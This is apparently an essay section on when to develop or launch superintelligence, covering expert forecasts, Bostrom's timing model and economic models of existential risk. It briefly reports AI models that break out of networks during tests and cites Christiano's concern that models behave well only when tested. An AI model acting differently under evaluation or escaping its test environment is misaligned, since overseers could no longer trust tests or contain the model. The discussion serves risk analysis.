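AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as natural pandemics, but the panel's experts do not seem to expect rapid AI progress to reduce those risks by much. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 15%, including 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, experts put the risk from AI at 2%, about 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate.

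### Why the benefits may arrive slowly

A new drug usually needs years of trials, because researchers must wait to see whether patients recover, relapse or suffer side effects. Faster thinking does little to shorten that wait, but AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so raising the success rate from one in ten to two in ten would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials.

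Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria and keep HIV under control, so many of the 2.5 million people who die of these diseases each year lack care rather than a scientific breakthrough. Several LEAP forecasters named poverty and weak health systems as the reasons deaths remain high, though some thought AI could also reduce poverty.

Pausing AI can do harm even when trials are slow. If every cure takes ten years to test, a cure discovered two years later reaches patients two years later. The deaths in between are the main harm of delay in Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. A laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test loses little if new ones arrive late, unless they are much better than those waiting to be tested. The growing backlogs that Codreanu and colleagues found suggest that this is becoming true of a good part of science.

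### Is the danger inherent or contingent?

Hinton comes close to treating loss of control as an inherent risk. He compares people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and sees few cases in nature where the less intelligent control the more intelligent. If he is right, the danger comes from the superior intelligence that developers are trying to create, so they could not remove the danger without giving up that intelligence.

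Even very pessimistic writers usually attach a condition to their predictions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but they do not rule out that another method could work. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether researchers can find a safe method, and prove it safe, before a company builds superintelligence.

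Those who call the risk contingent expect research and better design to reduce it. Amodei argues that slowing down could provide a year or two for research on giving models the intended goals, understanding how they work and testing them. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, proposes a different design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but would have no goals of its own and would not act. If agency is what makes AI dangerous, such a system could be intelligent and still safe. But customers want agents, and someone could turn a good predictor into one by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and carrying out the answer.

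Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, started from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% and calculated how far safety research might reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as a proposed safety limit allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the limit would take a little over 17 months. A company that did much of its safety research before advancing could reduce the total risk from 75% to 8%, even if the research were less productive than this. But Gan derived the 2.9 months from the AI Futures Project's guesses, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes. If each halving took several times longer, a year or two of research would achieve little.

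Engineers made steam boilers safe by studying the ones that burst. Researchers can do the same with AI only if the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. The incidents of 2026 give them small failures to study. But Christiano warns that models can notice when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a model that passes every test may still be unsafe in use. Loss of control is probably a contingent risk in principle. Until someone can reduce it and verify the result, though, a company that builds superintelligence takes much the same gamble as if the risk were inherent.

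Better engineering does less to reduce other dangers, such as misuse and concentration of power. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so developers can restrict who uses it but can't remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one. Only laws and institutions can reduce the risk of concentrated power, and making AI perfectly obedient could even increase it by giving whoever commands the AI a workforce that never refuses.

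### Could narrower AI deliver most of the benefit?

Some of the benefits come from AI that does one job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't plan, persuade people or break into a network.

People have also hardly begun to use the general models they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI frozen at its present abilities would still transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also expects further gains from new ways of using AI even if progress slows sharply. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warns that slowing AI could mean less growth and fewer new cures. But if automated AI research became too dangerous,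 the institute would encourage companies to move computing power and staff into applications.

LEAP's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much would be lost. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant, annual deaths from the three diseases still fall by 850,000, compared with 2 million in the rapid scenario, and life expectancy rises by six years instead of 16. The slow scenario keeps about two-fifths of each improvement. Some of that would have happened without any AI, so weaker AI contributes less than two-fifths. But models that prove famous theorems already surpass the AI in the slow scenario, so a freeze at the level of late 2026 might preserve more of the benefit.

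Giving up the remaining three-fifths would still be a large loss, and narrow systems would struggle to make up for it. AlphaFold needed a clearly defined problem and a large collection of known answers, which researchers lack for many of the hardest questions in medicine. General models can work on such questions, but the same abilities often make them both useful and dangerous. The coordination that let Claude agents check Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, for example, resembles that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

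Freezing AI would also preserve its present dangers. The models that took over the British institute's network already exist, and a freeze would not stop criminals from misusing them. A freeze could, however, prevent people from losing control of stronger systems, and it would give defenders time to repair their networks before stronger attackers arrived.

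## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

During a freeze on AI, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has warned about existential risk for more than two decades, calculates how long people alive today should wait for a safer launch. He finds that they should usually wait a few years at most, even if launching is very dangerous.

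Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The patient may die on the operating table but could gain many healthy years, and without the operation can expect to live only a few more months. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

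The analogy to surgery takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a failed launch could also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work.

### Launch now or never

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, a figure Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73. He then assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that death rate permanently would live another 1,400 years on average.

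If launching immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. This is the break-even risk for a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if life also became twice as good.

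Even 33% is far above the 5% risk that the median AI researcher estimated in 2023. But the calculation compares only launching now with never launching. Nobody should launch at a 90% risk if a few years of research could reduce it to 10%.

### How long to wait

Now suppose that people can choose the launch date. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, *p* the risk that launching now would kill everyone, and *r* the proportional rate at which safety research reduces *p*. After a successful launch, each survivor lives another 1/*m*₁ years on average, which is 1,400 years.

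Waiting one year reduces the risk by about *r* × *p*, which adds *rp*/*m*₁ expected years, and people also live through the year itself. But a fraction *m*₀ of them die during that year and lose their (1 − *p*) chance of living 1,400 more. Waiting is therefore better as long as

*rp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ and rearranging gives a simple rule, which is to wait while

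*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀).

Under this rule, people should wait longer if the risk starts higher, but they should launch at the same level of risk.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The continuous rate *r* is then −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. That takes 9.4 years. Bostrom's appendix derives the same date by maximizing expected years of life:

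*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the starting risk. In this example, someone alive today has a 79% chance of living until the launch and an 81% chance of surviving it, or 64% overall. An immediate launch would give them 50%.

The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the one for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. The published table gives 14.3 years for that case, but the formula gives 31.4, which is the figure used here. The second column is calculated from the rule.

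| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

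In Bostrom's model, a short wait is enough if research reduces the risk quickly. Waiting achieves little when research makes hardly any progress, so launching can maximize the life expectancy of people alive today even at a very high risk. If safety improves by only 1% a year, they live longest on average if someone launches superintelligence at a 69% risk of killing them all.

### The death rate during the wait

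The model makes waiting look deadlier than it is. Its death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, would mean over 200 million deaths in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, and the model spreads their risk of death evenly over every year, but most people will die near the end of that time.

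The timing rule still works when death rates change, as long as *m*₀ is the rate at the time of the decision. With a rate of 0.75%, people in the example should launch when the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%, and wait about 20 years, not 9.4. The exact wait is slightly under 20 years because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. This correction leaves the 97% figure unchanged but roughly doubles the wait in a case where Bostrom's table already recommends a long one.

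### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes what counts as valuable in the model. The table shows the results for the same example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Version | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
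| Discounted, twice as good, and each extra year worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |
| Discounted, and life after launch ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |

Discounting makes distant years count for less. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth 18. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as a year of life soon.

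A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, and it reverses the effect of discounting. If life stays as good as it is now, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people in this example with a 3% discount rate should still wait if the risk is above 34%, because they can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch.

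Few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double the years they have left. To allow for this caution, Bostrom makes each extra year worth less than the one before. In his main version, value is proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.74, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. The coin flip is worth 84% of the life the person already has, so they should refuse it. The exponent comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. Nobody knows whether it also describes how people would value extra centuries.

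### Why a late pause is worth more

Bostrom expects safety research to make rapid gains once a system capable of superintelligence exists, followed by much slower ones. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it before its launch and use it to speed up their own work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would drop to 26% in the first 1.3 years. The next five years would lower it only to 20%, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk started at 5%, the best pause would be under four months, and if it started at 80% or more, 6.3 years.

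Now suppose the system is still ten years away, and each year of research until then removes 5% of the risk, whereas the first year after the system exists removes 43%. If the risk starts at 50% and people can speed up development as much as they like, the best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The preference for a late pause depends on these rates, which nobody has measured. The recombinant DNA moratorium gives some support for pausing late, since most of the useful evidence came only after research resumed. But the model assumes that a system poses no danger until its launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. If an unlaunched superintelligence could escape in the same way, rushing to build one to study it would be much more dangerous than Bostrom's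 figures imply.

Someone also has to be able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its competitors, because such a pause ends by itself. But he puts current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. A longer pause would need an agreement or a government order, and he lists many ways these could backfire, for example by pushing the work into military programmes.

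### Letting tests decide

Bostrom also considers a launch date that depends on safety tests. Nobody knows the system's risk at first, so he treats seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the start would lower the average risk to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%.

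Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing shortened the average wait by up to two years in some and lengthened it by up to two years in others, but it always improved the expected outcome, by up to 3.6%. A fixed launch date cannot produce this gain because a system that keeps failing its tests would launch at the same time as one that keeps passing.

These gains require tests that accurately predict how a system will behave after launch. Christiano fears that a dangerous system might behave well only during tests. Such a system would pass every time, and people could then launch it earlier than they would have without tests.

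### Priority to the worse off

In the earlier example, with death rates typical of rich countries, the timing rule implies that an 80-year-old should want to wait about two years and a 20-year-old about 30. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who already live well, because they have less to lose.

Some philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view usually shortens the best wait before launching, since many of the worst off are old or sick and cannot wait for a safer launch. An exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. On that view the young have the stronger claim, and the best wait is much longer.

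Bostrom rejects the full cup view because old people would have reason to want much more time if old age didn't bring illness and loneliness. Even now, many want to live. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's model assumes that everyone gets the new medicine at once, which weakens his argument about the poor. If treatments for ageing reached poor countries as slowly as cures for malaria and tuberculosis have, people there would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else but benefit much less.

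### A chance of killing everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Critics pointed out that, in the basic model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is even worse, because the certain killing would leave survivors who could have children.

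Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same.

The first point is fair, but critics can make the same comparison with the more detailed versions of his model, in which launching at the best time often still has a 15–30% chance of killing everyone. His other point is less convincing, because a company that launched a system it believed had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would be doing more than letting technology advance.

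Surgery also differs from a launch because the patient agrees to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people want the trade. He expects most would think it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. That is only his guess, but Bostrom offers no evidence that people would accept the trade.

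Some critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model leaves these out. If one failed launch in ten left everyone alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as ordinary life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 88%.

### How much depends on the 1,400 years?

Several critics called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom considers it cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. The timing rule can show how much the figure matters. The table again starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and uses Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5%.

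| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 12% | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | Almost 100% | 19% | 9.1 years |

The exact lifespan hardly matters once it passes a few hundred years, but a modest gain would double the wait. The median LEAP expert expected US life expectancy to rise by only 16 years by 2100, even with rapid AI progress. Superintelligence might extend lives much more than the AI those experts had in mind, but their forecast is closer to the first row of the table than to Bostrom's.

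The model can favour launching superintelligence even if it is unlikely to cure ageing. With a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the break-even risk would still be 77%. The figure is this high because the basic model counts every extra century at full value, so a small chance of a very long life can outweigh a large risk of losing the years people have left. Someone who discounts the future or dislikes gambling with their life would accept much less risk.

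### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a pause. Halving the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25% lengthens the wait in the basic example from 9.4 to about 15 years. If the death rate fell to *m*₁, the basic rule would allow no launch while any risk remained.

Bostrom himself notes that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. In his scenario with the 1.3-year pause, reducing the death rate to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists lengthened the best pause to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

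Critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the factors he models in detail. He answered that research on ageing has made slow progress and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. If AI short of superintelligence could speed up this research, he thinks that would be another reason to pause late.

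The possibility also affects what a pause should cover. If a pause stopped the most powerful general models but left medical AI alone, medical AI would save lives during the pause and so reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom's main results leave this out because they assume a constant death rate before launch.

Some critics also suggested preserving the brains of people who die during a pause, in the hope that a later superintelligence could revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods are good enough, but notes that hardly anyone has used them in decades.

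### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom considers that people care about others. Old people may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. But this argument covers only people who are already alive. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations, and that the model leaves out this preference.

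Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, since he can answer anyone who calls the advice reckless by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis supports no particular policy, and he told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one of several plausible theories in a "moral parliament", each with some influence over a decision.

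This theory omits what many people would consider the worst thing about extinction, though it is reasonable to study one theory at a time. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

Even moderate concern for the future pushes back the best launch date. In the basic example, launching after 9.4 years gives people alive today an average of 910 more years of life. Waiting 20 years reduces that by about 11%, to 813 years, but cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Anyone willing to make that trade should wait about twice as long as is optimal in Bostrom's model.

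### The impersonal view

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) takes the impersonal view and argues that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion equally valuable years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay.

Häggström recalls a similar claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 19 months. A 19-month pause would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by even that amount, assuming it did no other harm.

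Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom cites, calculates the best date to launch superintelligence on the impersonal view. It weighs state risks, such as nuclear war, against transition risks, such as the danger of launching superintelligence. State risks build up for as long as humanity stays at its present level of technology, while transition risks come from the step to a new level.

Write *m* for the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Waiting a year reduces the transition risk by *r* × *p*, but carries a probability *m* of losing the (1 − *p*) chance of success. Waiting is better while *rp* > *m*(1 − *p*), or

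*p* > *m* / (*r* + *m*).

This is Bostrom's rule with *m*₁ set to zero and humanity's risk of extinction in place of a person's risk of death. If *m* is 0.1% a year and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. In Bostrom's model, they should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. Nearly all of this difference comes from replacing a 2.5% yearly chance of death with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

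Even 0.1% a year may be too high, since it adds up to about 7% by 2100. The LEAP experts' estimates leave only about 5% for all non-AI catastrophes that would kill over a tenth of humanity, and most of those would not cause extinction. But a pause could create new dangers, such as a war over suspected cheating. If these raised *m* to 1% a year, the best wait would fall to about 17 years, with a launch risk of 9%.

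Binder also noted that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of about 9%, even if the risk to humanity was only 0.1% a year. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% could lead that government to launch decades earlier than would be best for everyone else.

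## Economic models of growth, learning and existential risk

Bostrom's timing rule is based mostly on years of life. Economists have built models that also include income, which AI might raise very quickly. In some of these models, people learn how dangerous a technology is while they decide how fast to adopt it.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones assumes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. Over that time, consumption per person rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*). If humanity survives, consumption per person stays at that level forever.

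Write *u*(*c*) for the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) for the extra utility from a little more of it. Another year of AI adds about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to yearly utility, but has a probability δ of destroying all of *u*(*c*). Society should keep running the AI as long as

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) < *g*/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

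How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the table, the row for γ = 1.5 is calculated from Jones's formula, and the other rows are Jones's own.

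| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 2, utility has an upper limit. If the average American now has a utility of 6, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, a small gain to weigh against existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from ordinary choices about saving and work, so they are a weak guide to how people would value a 55-fold rise in consumption.

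The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

Poorer people have more to gain. With γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes half the American average should want the AI to run for about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice the average should not want it to run at all. This assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but the LEAP panel expected developing countries to gain less from rapid AI progress.

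### When AI also lengthens lives

In another version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI, and growth then rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Jones calculates the break-even risk, at which adopting AI is no better or worse than forgoing it. He repeats the calculation for an AI that makes consumption unlimited immediately and for one that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

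| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For people who are already well off, a longer life is worth far more than unlimited wealth. Extra consumption adds little as utility nears its upper bound, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting. Extinction and ordinary death both shorten lives, so a large enough fall in the risk of one can offset some risk of the other.

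Halving the death rate is a very optimistic assumption, since it doubles life expectancy. The median LEAP expert expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 5% in advanced economies and to make American life expectancy in 2100 only about 12% higher than slow progress would. With those figures and γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 8%, which is well below 29% but above the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%.

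When Jones nearly eliminates discounting of the future, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the effect on the break-even risk depends on whether AI reduces deaths. If AI does not affect the death rate, the break-even risk falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever, and Jones counts everyone in it.

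Like Bostrom's 97%, the 91% applies only to a choice between now and never. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the chance to delay until the risk has fallen, and this omission is its weakest point. A follow-up to the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause. After its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results showed that in some cases society should pause before using the AI.

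### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of income, *s*, people should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *V* is about 180. With a conservative η of 0.01 and a 1% risk, people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

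Jones's main example is less cautious and assumes a 1% risk over ten years, at most half of which can be removed by spending. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP, or roughly $4.5 trillion, every year for a decade to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, so Jones had to guess. Safety research also depends on a limited number of trained people, so it seems unlikely that it could usefully absorb trillions of dollars a year.

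Slowing AI development is another way to give up economic output for safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. By Jones's figures, eliminating a 1% risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP, so a pause that eliminated that risk would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

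### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's first model, people are safe as soon as they stop using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that other dangerous technologies already exist, so people would remain in danger even if progress stopped. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes the risk of catastrophe is usually above zero and may be high.

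Their argument starts from state risk, which builds up with time. The total is

*X* = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there),

and humanity survives with probability e^(−*X*). Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, so it halves *X*. Stopping for good means taking the same yearly risk for ever, which ends in ruin for the reason that Taleb and his co-authors gave.

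Speeding up technology helps only if later technology is safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because people will spend more on safety as they get richer, since they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. The yearly risk would rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The curvature that γ measures gives people a reason to spend on safety in this model, and a reason to stop AI early in Jones's.

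In their simulation, the yearly risk is now about 0.1% and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for ever. If technology leapt ten years ahead, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap would therefore make survival less likely if it carried a risk of more than about 1.1%. Most estimates of the danger from superintelligence are much higher than that.

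Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new level of technology. Faster progress shortens the period of risk but may make each year more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. The table shows the effect of doubling that speed.

| Power | Yearly risk | Total risk over the same advances |
|---|---|---|
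| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Half |
| ½ | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

At a power of 1, each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the next one reduces it. Above 1, developing technologies faster increases the total risk. This is probably the right assumption for AI, because companies that move faster have less time to study one model's failures before they build the next.

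Even then, the safest speed is not zero. Suppose the state risk is *s* a year and the transition risk is *k* × *v*², where *v* is speed and today's speed is 1. An advance that now takes a year would take 1/*v* years, with a total risk of

*s*/*v* + *k* × *v*,

which is lowest when *v* is the square root of *s*/*k*. If *s* is 0.1% and *k* is 1%, the safest speed is about a third of today's, and it cuts the total risk by 43%. A passage from the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the general point that the risk-minimizing growth rate can be finite but remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

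Sensible policy can make faster development safer. If one system for detecting new viruses in wastewater protects against every laboratory, guarding against ten simultaneous experiments costs no more than guarding against one. But each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that less protection can be shared than their model assumes.

The model's weakest assumption is that governments will spend the right amount on safety as people grow richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note that a lack of coordination could prevent this. They also warn that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth adds to the risk, the AI may never take the necessary precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

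Their result also concerns slowing technology as a whole, not AI alone. A pause on AI would prolong other dangers only if AI would have helped to end them, and the LEAP experts' forecasts give little support for the idea that it would.

### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the risk over time, whereas Jones's society knows it in advance. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology then suffers damage worth one to five times its output, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.

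Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ₀ is the initial probability of disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive (here 0.05 a year), the probability after *t* quiet years is

μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀).

It falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its extra output today exceeds μ × λ × η × *D*, where η is the chance that it could not switch back and *D* is the discounted value of the damage and lost output. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the others follow more quickly as confidence grows.

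If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last sector should switch to the new one after about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, the last sector should wait almost 60 years. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the damage grows with the technology's power. At a 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times that amount. The benefits grow in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them. Faster growth lengthens the wait only where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces, and where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

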